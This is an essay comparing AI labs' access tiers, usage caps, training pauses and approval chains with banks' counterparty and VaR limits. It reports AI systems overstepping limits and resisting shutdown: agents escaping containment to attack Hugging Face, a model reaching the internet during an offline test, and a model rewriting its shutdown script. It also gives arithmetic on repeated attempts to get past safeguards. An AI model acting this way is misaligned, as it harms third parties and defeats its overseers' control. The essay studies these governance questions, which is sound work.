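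The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, Anthropic had good reason to keep the model from the public, since exploiting flaws is mostly what attackers need. The benefit to the defenders in Project Glasswing is less clear, because they first have to find the flaws.

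On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In April Anthropic had chosen which organisations got access, but in June anyone could use the new model, and the safeguards determined which requests it handled.

The November release combined the two methods. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

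The two products share a model, so only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using the abilities that Anthropic reserves for Mythos customers. A reliable way around those safeguards would give every Fable user much of what the approved organisations have.

The quality of the safeguards also determines which tiers a developer can open. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. A release to a few vetted organisations depends less on classifiers, because the developer has some idea who its users are.

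OpenAI similarly restricts Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. Its *Safety* page also lists a separate cybersecurity product, GPT-6 Cyber, from November. Both companies let ordinary customers use a very capable model but limit what it can do in a few dangerous subjects.

It is hard to infer much about risk from these releases. Anthropic expanded access from selected organisations to the general public in about two months. Its safeguards may have improved enough, or it may have expected rivals to catch up and wanted the revenue, and the dates fit both explanations.

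A quiet period after a release isn't very informative either. Suppose an observer thinks a release is equally likely to carry a 1% or a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe, and six months pass without one. The chance of that is 99.5% in the first case and 94.9% in the second, so the observer should raise the probability of the safer case from 50% to about 51%.

### Clients of a bank and users of a model

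A bank's counterparty limit is the most it is willing to have at stake if one client or trading partner fails to pay. The bank checks who the client is and how sound its finances are, sets the limit, and counts the client's debts to every desk against it. Suppose the limit is €50 million, and the client has borrowed €30 million from one desk and could owe €15 million on currency trades with another. A third desk can then lend it only €5 million, even if that desk has plenty of room under its own limits.

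An access tier resembles the first part of this process, the check. Working in cybersecurity or biomedical research is a criterion for admission, much as a sound balance sheet is at a bank. But a tier by itself doesn't limit how much an approved organisation can use the model, so the developer can't say that the organisation has used 90% of its allowance.

Exposure caps could set a numerical limit on use, but use is only loosely related to harm. A euro owed by one client costs the bank about as much as a euro owed by another if neither pays, but requests can differ widely in the harm they might do. One customer might send a million requests about spreadsheets while another sends a hundred about a power station's control system.

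The possible losses also differ in size. A bank can lose no more on a loan than the client owes, whereas a malicious user of an AI model can do far more damage to other people than the user paid for access.

Banks' checks against money laundering are a closer match for access tiers. In both cases the harm falls mostly on outsiders, and the firm has to ask what a client is doing as well as whether it can pay. These checks are rules about whom to serve. They don't divide a risk appetite among business units, for example by allowing the currency desk a set amount of laundered money each year. Access tiers are the same kind of rule, so they can be useful without being risk limits in the Financial Stability Board's sense.

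### Five caps on exposure

A developer could limit use in at least five ways.

| Cap | What it would restrain | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | The number of people who might misuse the model | One admitted user may be enough |
| Requests per user | Repeated attempts to get past the safeguards | An attacker opens several accounts |
| Length of autonomous work | Attacks that take the model many hours | The attacker saves the work and starts a new session |
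| Number of running copies | Many attacks at once, or one fault appearing in many places | A single copy may be enough |
| Internal use | Damage to the developer's own systems, and unsupervised AI research | Staff want the most capable model for their work |

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview for safety, but it did so by choosing organisations rather than by capping the number of users.

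Developers have also capped internal use for safety reasons. Anthropic restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing and tightened its monitoring, according to Johnson. In August, OpenAI similarly paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

The other three caps are harder to interpret, because a developer has commercial reasons to set them anyway. Computing capacity is scarce, and a customer who runs fifty copies of a model overnight costs more to serve than one who asks it a few questions. One way to tell commercial reasons from safety reasons is to see what would make the developer raise the cap. If a customer can raise it by paying more, it is part of the price. If the developer raises it when new chips arrive, it rations capacity. A safety cap should stay the same in both cases and tighten when the model becomes more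 capable or its safeguards get worse.

A cap on requests can do some good when safeguards fail at random. Suppose that Astra refused each of an attacker's attempts with a probability of 91.5%, its refusal rate on OpenAI's trick prompts, independently of the others. The chance that at least one got through would be

1 − 0.915³ ≈ 23% after three attempts

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59% after ten attempts

Cutting off the attacker after three attempts would help a lot. (Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of defence, so these figures don't estimate how often attacks on Astra succeed.) But the developer has to count only suspicious requests, because an ordinary programmer may need hundreds of requests a day, and a cap that allows this would also give the attacker hundreds of tries.

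A limit on the length of autonomous work has a similar weakness. Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser in OpenAI's laboratory. An eight-hour limit would have interrupted it three times, but an attacker who keeps the model's notes and code can give them to a fresh session and carry on. The limit would work much better if someone at the developer reviewed the work before the next session, though that would be expensive for customers with harmless overnight jobs.

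The number of running copies matters partly because copies of a model share its faults. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) argues that adding more AI agents built on one model doesn't spread risk the way adding different investments does. Capping the number of copies limits how many systems a shared fault could affect at once.

### A million sessions

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, adapt a formula that banks use to estimate the expected loss on a loan. A bank multiplies the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the loan it would then lose, and the amount outstanding. For an AI agent, the factors are the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and the "blast radius", or how far the harm can reach.

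The probability may look tiny for one session and still be intolerable for a product. Take an illustrative chance of catastrophe of 6.6 in 10,000 per session, and a million sessions a year:

0.00066 × 1,000,000 = 660 catastrophes a year

The calculation is only illustrative, since nobody has measured such a probability and a product that caused 660 mass-casualty events a year would soon be withdrawn. It shows that a limit on the risk per session doesn't limit the total risk unless someone also limits the number of sessions. An AI company that halves the number of sessions halves the expected number of catastrophes, provided that the remaining sessions are as dangerous on average as the ones it cut.

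The average would be 660 a year even if sessions weren't independent. But if a hidden fault made thousands of them fail together, most years might have few failures and a handful might have many more.

The same arithmetic also shows how little a cap can do by itself. Suppose a developer will accept an expected 1 catastrophe in 1,000 years. At 6.6 in 10,000 per session, it could allow

0.001 ÷ 0.00066 ≈ 1.5 sessions a year

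which is hardly a product. To allow a million sessions, it would have to get the probability down to one in a billion per session. Even if test sessions were perfectly realistic, it would take about three billion of them without a catastrophe to be 95% confident of that figure.

Another problem is that dangerous users are not spread evenly among sessions, and for some harms one successful user is enough. If 1,000 people try to cause a catastrophe with a model and the developer keeps out half of them, how much this helps depends on how likely each person is to succeed.

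| Each attacker's chance of success | Chance of at least one success, 1,000 attackers | With 500 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | 99.3% |

Caps on volume are most useful as an addition to safeguards that already stop nearly everyone. Keeping out half the attackers halves the chance that at least one succeeds when success is very unlikely, but it barely lowers that chance when there are many attackers and each has a 1% chance of success.

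Even the reduction from 1,000 to 500 overstates the effect of a simple cap on users. If a developer cuts its users from two million to one million by closing registration early, it mostly turns away people with no bad intentions, and a determined attacker will find another way in. Vetting is more promising because it can remove attackers at a higher rate than other users, so which users a developer admits probably matters more than how many.

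The objection is weaker for harms that depend on quantity. A fraudster who needs to deceive 100,000 people has to use the model a lot, so a request limit hinders them. Someone who wants instructions for a pathogen may need them only once, so the same limit may not stop them. Nagaraj and Lee similarly hold that only prevention works against irreversible harm if no review can intercept the final action in time.

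### Weights that nobody can recall

All these caps depend on the developer continuing to run the model on its own computers. The developer can then tighten a safeguard, close an account or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

A developer gives up these powers when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then download the model, run it and modify it. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes the guardrails on such models as trivial to remove. FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, says in *Security Stress Test* that a developer can't patch copies already in circulation, so once someone shares a way around the safeguards, it keeps working indefinitely.

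The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released before people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer notes that the model was eventually pulled, but copies continued to circulate.

Releasing a model's weights resembles writing a bank guarantee with no maximum and no expiry date. A bank can usually bring its risk back under the limit by selling a bad position, even at a loss. A developer that discovers a year after release that its open model is more dangerous than it thought has no equivalent option, because it cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

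Suppose a model adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. If the developer hosts it and withdraws it after one year, the total is 0.1%. If it publishes the weights and the yearly chance stays the same for ten years, the total is about 1%. The yearly chance could rise if people build better tools around the model, or fall if defences improve or newer models make the old one irrelevant to attackers.

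On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open models, set out how it would make this decision. Its 12-page policy summary requires separate approvals for the hosted service and the open weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek grades a model separately in each area and does not use overall capability rankings, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* in the *Beijing News* (赵, 2026). The conditions in the table come from *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (程, 2026).

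| Tier | How the model compares with others in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may release them |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading models at the frontier | Analysis against fixed "red lines", strict safeguards, and approval by an internal ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
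| L3 | At or above the leading models at the frontier | No release unless the red-line analysis shows a documented safety margin |

Before publishing any model's weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that protect its hosted service, since those filters don't come with the weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, recently tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite a script meant to shut it down. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried in 12% of cases with the service's filters active and in 40% without them. A developer that looked only at the 12% figure would badly underestimate how often the downloadable version tries this. Still, the test covers one worrying behaviour in an artificial setting, and nobody can convert either figure into a probability of catastrophe.

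DeepSeek's risk estimates are also supposed to record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, 程 reports. OpenAI's thresholds don't include the cumulative contribution. A developer that consistently tracked the cumulative contribution could notice when many small additions had become a large one. But DeepSeek's three tiers depend on comparisons between models, and no tier sets a maximum for the cumulative figure.

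Outsiders may not see how DeepSeek applies any of this. The policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, a day after it went up, although users had saved copies, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网).

The same report says that Alibaba and Tencent will instead reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open release. That makes sense for a company committed to publishing weights, because it can't give different users different safeguards. The protection has to be in the model itself, where it also affects legitimate security researchers.

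### What rivals' releases do to a cap

DeepSeek's tiers move whenever another company releases a stronger model. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* recounts that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Suppose DeepSeek had a model slightly better at hacking than any open model in June but slightly worse than Kimi K3. Under the December policy, it would have counted as L2 in June, requiring a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but as L1 in August, requiring neither.

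Like any baseline that includes rivals' models, this one lets one company's bold release lower the requirements for all the others. The red lines could prevent this because they are meant to stay fixed, but DeepSeek requires an analysis against them only from L2 upwards. Checking models against the red lines at L1 too would close this gap, but it would mean more testing for models that may add almost no risk.

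Hosted models have the same problem. In June, Anthropic warned that other companies could have models of Mythos' class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, according to EM360Tech (2026). If that happens, keeping Mythos from an attacker may only send the attacker to another developer. Suppose three developers offer equally capable models, and two of them stop 99% of attackers while the third stops half. Roughly half of the attackers who try all three will get what they want, nearly all of them from the third.

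When a bank refuses a loan because of a counterparty limit, the limit protects the bank even if the client then borrows from a competitor. But an AI developer's cap is meant to protect the public, and the public is no safer if a restricted user gets the same help from someone else.

Access tiers can still delay dangerous access, which is valuable if defenders use the time to repair software. The value of a restriction like Project Glasswing's depends on how much they repair before rivals catch up. After that, it mostly drives away the developer's customers. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that closed models already face cheaper competitors that customers can run themselves.

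### Limits on the pace of development

Caps on one model lose value as others catch up, so a developer might try to limit how quickly new models arrive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes that American law limit this pace. Amodei thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants the most advanced companies to slow down.

Two of his five principles for legislation concern speed. One would require a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The other would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds if safety and security haven't improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training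 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Anthropic is trying a short version of the waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an industry newsletter. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei proposes that the law require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He calls Anthropic's own steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company's wait could grow over time.

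A fixed wait has little effect while progress is slow and more as it speeds up. If a new generation of models takes 120 days to develop, a 14-day wait adds at most 12%. If AI research assistants cut that to 20 days, the same wait could add up to 70%. And if development became almost instantaneous, each new generation would still have to wait its turn:

365 ÷ 14 ≈ 26 generations a year

365 ÷ 90 ≈ 4 generations a year

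The wait would therefore limit the speed of a process in which each model builds the next, as a precaution against runaway self-improvement should. A 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, which is alarmingly fast, so the choice between 14 and 90 days matters a great deal.

The rule leaves some room for interpretation, because someone has to decide which models "advance the frontier" and which research counts as safety work. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating in training could make the model both safer and more capable. The delay may also be shorter in practice than the rule specifies, because a company's older models can continue with the research during the wait.

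Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic wants the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

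An alternative is to limit the computing power that companies may devote to AI research and development. According to Johnson, Amodei is open to this but prefers pauses in training because they reward companies for building safer technology. His preference is understandable, since a company could stay within a computing limit without spending anything on safety but could end a pause only by improving its safeguards.

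A computing limit is still the proposal that most resembles a bank's limits, because computing power is measured in units that can be added up. A company could divide a total among its research teams, let one team transfer what it didn't use to another, and check the total every day. But computing power measures the effort that goes into AI research, which is only loosely connected to catastrophic harm. If researchers find a way to get the same results with a tenth of the computing power, a company could make far more dangerous progress without exceeding its limit.

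Some critics object to letting Amodei choose the speed at all. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to his first essay on the subject, from September, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. A slowdown can benefit the company in the lead. This objection applies most clearly to the voluntary measures, which Anthropic designed for itself and can drop. It applies less to the legislation, since Amodei also wants the government or licensed outside testers to be able to block releases and internal training, as Parekh describes. But a leading company would still have helped write the rules, and a rule that freezes everyone's position for 90 days appeals more to the company in first place.

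## Who may approve more risk, in written rules and reported cases

A limit restrains people only if they can't raise it themselves. Banks therefore have rules about who may accept how much risk, who must be told when a limit is exceeded, and who checks that everyone else did their job. AI developers have similar rules, but these mostly cover who decides whether a model can go ahead.

### From the trader back up to the board

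In the hypothetical bank with two desks, the bond trader has a value-at-risk (VaR) limit of €10 million and the bond desk has a limit of €30 million. If the trader wants €12 million, the head of the desk can agree, provided the desk stays within its own limit. If the desk has no room left, its head has to ask for more of the division's €60 million. If the division has no room either, the request goes to executives who answer to the board. Banks delegate authority in this way, with larger requests requiring approval from more senior people.

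The arrangement would be weak if everyone in it earned a bonus from trading, so the Financial Stability Board also gives duties to people outside the business lines. Heads of business lines must report breaches promptly to the chief risk officer and must not interfere with that officer's work. The chief risk officer takes any breach that threatens the whole bank's risk appetite to the chief executive and the board. Internal auditors check whether staff are finding and reporting breaches properly.

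The chief executive needs a policy for notifying the bank's supervisor of serious breaches, and supervisors should look through board minutes for evidence that the directors did not merely "rubber stamp" what management proposed.

### Moving a limit between desks

When a desk exceeds its limit, it can cut its position, or someone with enough authority can temporarily approve the excess. The Financial Stability Board also allows a bank to raise one unit's limit within its overall risk appetite. Senior management and, where appropriate, the board must approve the increase. To make room for it, the bank can cut risk in another unit, transfer that unit's unused limit, or increase its own risk capacity, for example by raising capital.

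A transfer that looks neutral may still add risk. Suppose the bond desk wants €50 million instead of €30 million, and the currency desk gives up €20 million of its €40 million. The two limits add up to €70 million before and after. But if the desks' results are uncorrelated and both use their limits in full, the combined VaR rises:

before: √(30² + 40²) = 50

after: √(50² + 20²) ≈ 53.9

More of the division's risk now comes from one desk, so gains at the other offset less of it. The division would exceed its €60 million limit once the correlation passed 0.35, compared with 0.46 before. To keep the total unchanged, a risk manager has to recalculate the combined figure and may have to give the bond desk less than the currency desk gave up.

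AI developers, whose thresholds share no unit, can't make such transfers, but they can still settle who may accept a risk.

### Who decides at an AI developer

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

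The advisory group has little power of its own. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may make decisions without the group's participation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, recommends removing the leadership's ability to override the group.

That would go further than the Financial Stability Board's principles, which don't give a bank's chief risk officer a veto over everything either. The bigger difference is that a bank's board approves a total amount of risk in advance, while OpenAI's board steps in afterwards if it disagrees with the chief executive's decision. A bank's chief executive must ask the board before exceeding that total, but OpenAI's can accept remaining risk without any stated maximum, apart from the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently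 minimize" severe harm.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the company could deploy it. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors. The board therefore had a say over the rules earlier than it did over a particular model.

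The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* comes closest to a bank's arrangement. Under it, companies should assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that management, and independently assuring that it works. These responsibilities correspond to those of a bank's board, business line, chief risk officer and internal audit. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk.

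OpenAI's response to the Code gives fairly little detail on this point. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns oversight for EU purposes to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for further detail. It doesn't explain how those directors could stop a release that the chief executive had approved.

### An amount to spend or a review to pass

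No major developer has published a rule that lets a team accept a stated amount of catastrophic risk on its own. Teams instead get permission to pass defined stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

Some of OpenAI's rules come close to delegated authority. The *Preparedness Framework* covers a new deployment only if the model might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. Releases that an earlier report already covers can go ahead without a new one. This resembles a trader's mandate, which permits a type of deal, but it has no counterpart to the trader's €10 million, and the rule doesn't require a count of such releases. The framework requires a fresh look after significant changes to how people can use a model. Its examples include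 fine-tuning and the release of weights, but not a doubling of the number of users.

OpenAI's staff have more delegated power to stop work than to accept risk. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), they must pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI itself says only that it "expects" the teams to pause, but they don't need to convince the chief executive first.

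Stopping should require less evidence than continuing. If a needless pause costs $1 million and a real incident would cost $500 million, the team should pause whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 in 500. Few people can recognise a chance that small under pressure, so a rule to stop unless they are sure the alert is false is better than asking them to estimate the chance.

Delegating an amount of risk would be much harder. For example, a developer could let each of ten product managers make ten decisions a year, each adding at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. The hundred decisions together could add about 1 in 1,000, and the board could decide whether that was acceptable. But a manager has no way to tell a decision that adds 1 in 100,000 from one that adds 1 in 10,000. If all hundred decisions added 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 1 in 100.

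Reviews at fixed stages are a reasonable response to this ignorance. They let a developer examine a few large decisions closely, but the small decisions made between reviews can add up unnoticed.

### How JPMorgan got round its own limit

JPMorgan Chase had a full limit hierarchy in 2012 and still lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs what happened. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, held the positions.

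In mid-January, the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days. The bank's reporting worked, and the news reached the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, who temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million.

The office had also been developing a new VaR model. When the bank adopted it at the end of January, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, well below its limit, although the positions were as risky as before. The traders kept trading, and the portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March. A task force the bank later set up found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets. One formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which probably halved the measured volatility.

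The new model halved the measured risk, so a $95 million limit allowed roughly as much risk as a $190 million limit would have under the old model. The bank's model review group approved the change, but it attracted less attention from senior people than a request for another $95 million would have.

The bank had other warnings besides VaR. The office breached its limits and advisory levels more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. One measure indicated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, close to the eventual loss, but a risk manager in the office dismissed it as "garbage". In May, the bank disclosed the losses and returned to the old model.

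AI developers could make the same mistake. OpenAI expects to revise the marks on its biology tests, and it may have good reasons. But switching to a test on which the same model scores lower also lets the company take more risk under the same limit, even if no one intended it. Someone outside the team that wants to release the model should approve the change after seeing both the old and new scores.

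### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that on 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents it was testing had left their closed environment and were attacking Hugging Face. It shut the agents down and stopped any research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed its workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

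On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls, a model gained internet access during a test that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The table puts the same questions to these pauses and to JPMorgan's first breach.

| | JPMorgan, January 2012 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | OpenAI, September–October 2026 |
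|---|---|---|---|
| Which limit? | VaR limits for the office and the whole bank | No numerical limit; an attack by its agents, then signs that Astra might be Critical | A ban on internet access during a test |
| Who noticed? | The bank's risk staff | OpenAI | OpenAI reported it five days later |
| Who decided? | Chief executive and chief risk officer | OpenAI, which named no person or committee in its August announcement | OpenAI |
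| What changed? | The limit, then the way of measuring risk | Conduct, then stricter security rules | Conduct, then stricter security rules |

OpenAI responded more cautiously than JPMorgan, because it stopped work while JPMorgan raised its limit, but this may only show that organisations become careful after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, whereas JPMorgan's January breach had not yet cost it much. Once its losses became clear, JPMorgan also stopped the trading and went back to the stricter model.

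A ban on internet access also differs from a VaR limit because any access breaks it. Nobody has to estimate how much access a model had, and there is no small excess for a manager to approve. This makes breaches easier to recognise, but the ban doesn't measure how much risk the company runs while everyone obeys it.

Three episodes can't establish how either kind of organisation usually behaves. A developer that paused after only half of its serious incidents would still have a one-in-four chance of pausing after both of two incidents. These cases are also unusual in being public. Banks deal with many breaches that never make the news, and a developer that carried on after an incident would have little reason to announce it. JPMorgan's losses show that a limit hierarchy can fail badly, but not how often it does.

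The decision to pause was also OpenAI's alone. A bank has to explain a serious breach to a supervisor that can order it to act. During the September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

### When work may start again

A bank limit comes with its own condition for resuming. The trader who is €10 million over has to bring the VaR down by €10 million, and everyone knows this before the breach occurs. (JPMorgan met the condition by changing the measure, so it isn't foolproof.)

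OpenAI had one relevant condition in writing before either pause. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". This requires OpenAI to decide what would be good enough, but because OpenAI also writes the standard, it could in principle satisfy the condition with a weak answer. When it wrote the condition in April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still planning the update.

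OpenAI can fairly reply that it did set requirements in practice, since only work with Astra that met its stricter security rules could continue. This condition is more useful than the one in the framework, but OpenAI announced it only after suspecting that Astra had reached the threshold.

The conditions for ending the pauses were similar. In August, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller training runs before it started its largest run, but didn't say how much would be enough. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that the company gave no date either. Kahn reports that in September, OpenAI promised to confirm that it had closed the gap in its controls and to have testers attack the system again. OpenAI told Condon's agency, the Associated Press, that it would resume only when it was "confident" it had additional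 safeguards.

All of these conditions point in a sensible direction, but none specifies a threshold for meeting it. After the September incident, an outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI's standard for resuming in August was too low, or whether the standard was good and OpenAI missed something while testing against it. Kahn concludes that the August measures were insufficient. Another possible explanation is that they were unfinished, since OpenAI had described some of them as only partly in place at the time.

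A developer can't list every repair in advance, because it doesn't know what will break. It could still commit in advance to a general test. For example, it might require 300 varied attempts by independent testers to defeat the repaired controls, with no successes. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so a clean result would be decent evidence that the rate was below 1%, at least for attacks like the ones the testers tried. The number matters less than the fact that the company would have chosen it before it had an expensive cluster of computers standing idle.

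OpenAI made a substantial change before it resumed frontier training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October that the company had barred all internet access for that training. A ban is easier to verify than confidence, and OpenAI could have named it in September as a condition for resuming.

For its November postponement, Anthropic instead gave a date, January at the earliest. Anyone can check whether that date has passed, but its passing doesn't make a model safer. A developer could promise to resume no earlier than a given date and only after the repaired controls had passed a test.

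### Changing the rules themselves

A developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask for an exception or rewrite the rule. Rewriting is often justified, because a company that never changed its rules would be managing the wrong risks. Most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

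In a bank, the board approves the whole framework, and regulators set capital requirements that the board can't override. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and leadership decides, as it does for models. The people the rules restrain can therefore loosen them, unless the board intervenes. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is somewhat stricter. Material changes go to the board's safety committee and the Irish directors for oversight, and OpenAI must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

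OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also says in advance that OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a less protected system. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would no longer reduce it by much. To avoid a race to the bottom, the framework requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm the rival's release, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support its claim that it does.

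The clause also rules out any change that would meaningfully increase the overall risk, and whether a change does so depends on who gets past which safeguards. Suppose that the rival's safeguards let through 50% of attackers, that OpenAI's let through 1%, and that OpenAI is considering weaker ones that would let through 49%. If success with one company is independent of success with the other, the share of attackers who get help from at least one company is

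before: 1 − 0.50 × 0.99 = 50.5%

after: 1 − 0.50 × 0.51 = 74.5%

This is a large increase, and OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards. But if every attacker who could beat OpenAI's safeguards could also beat the rival's, the share would be 50% before and after, so OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards. The clause is dangerous in the first case but sound in the second, and a developer rarely knows how much the two groups of attackers overlap. The bank faces the same difficulty with correlated desks, but it has years of daily results for both desks.

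Anthropic made a more far-reaching change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version replaced this commitment with safety goals, regular public risk reports, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models.

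The Future of Life Institute calls this a "walk-back" and urges Anthropic to reverse it to restore the credibility of its commitments. Anthropic responded that its commitment to scaling safely hasn't changed and that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to pause, Axios reported in August.

Anthropic's argument is strongest if rivals would continue while it paused, which was a fair assumption in February. It is weaker as an argument against having any commitment, because a company could promise to pause for a limited time or on condition that its main rivals do the same. Anthropic postponed a major training run in November without being obliged to, so it was able to pause without a promise. That doesn't settle whether a commitment is needed, because a commitment matters most when a company would rather not keep it, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it has been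 in that position since February.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Written rules about who may object don't help much if people are afraid to use them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) gives both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

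OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". An investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and the company insisted the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that OpenAI's communications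 about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality policy while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce a real policy more eagerly against people who cause it trouble. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the policy and what the researchers shared, and to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar things for other reasons. Without that information, the case is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent, though it is better evidence that the company's safety staff lack the protection a bank gives its most senior risk officer.

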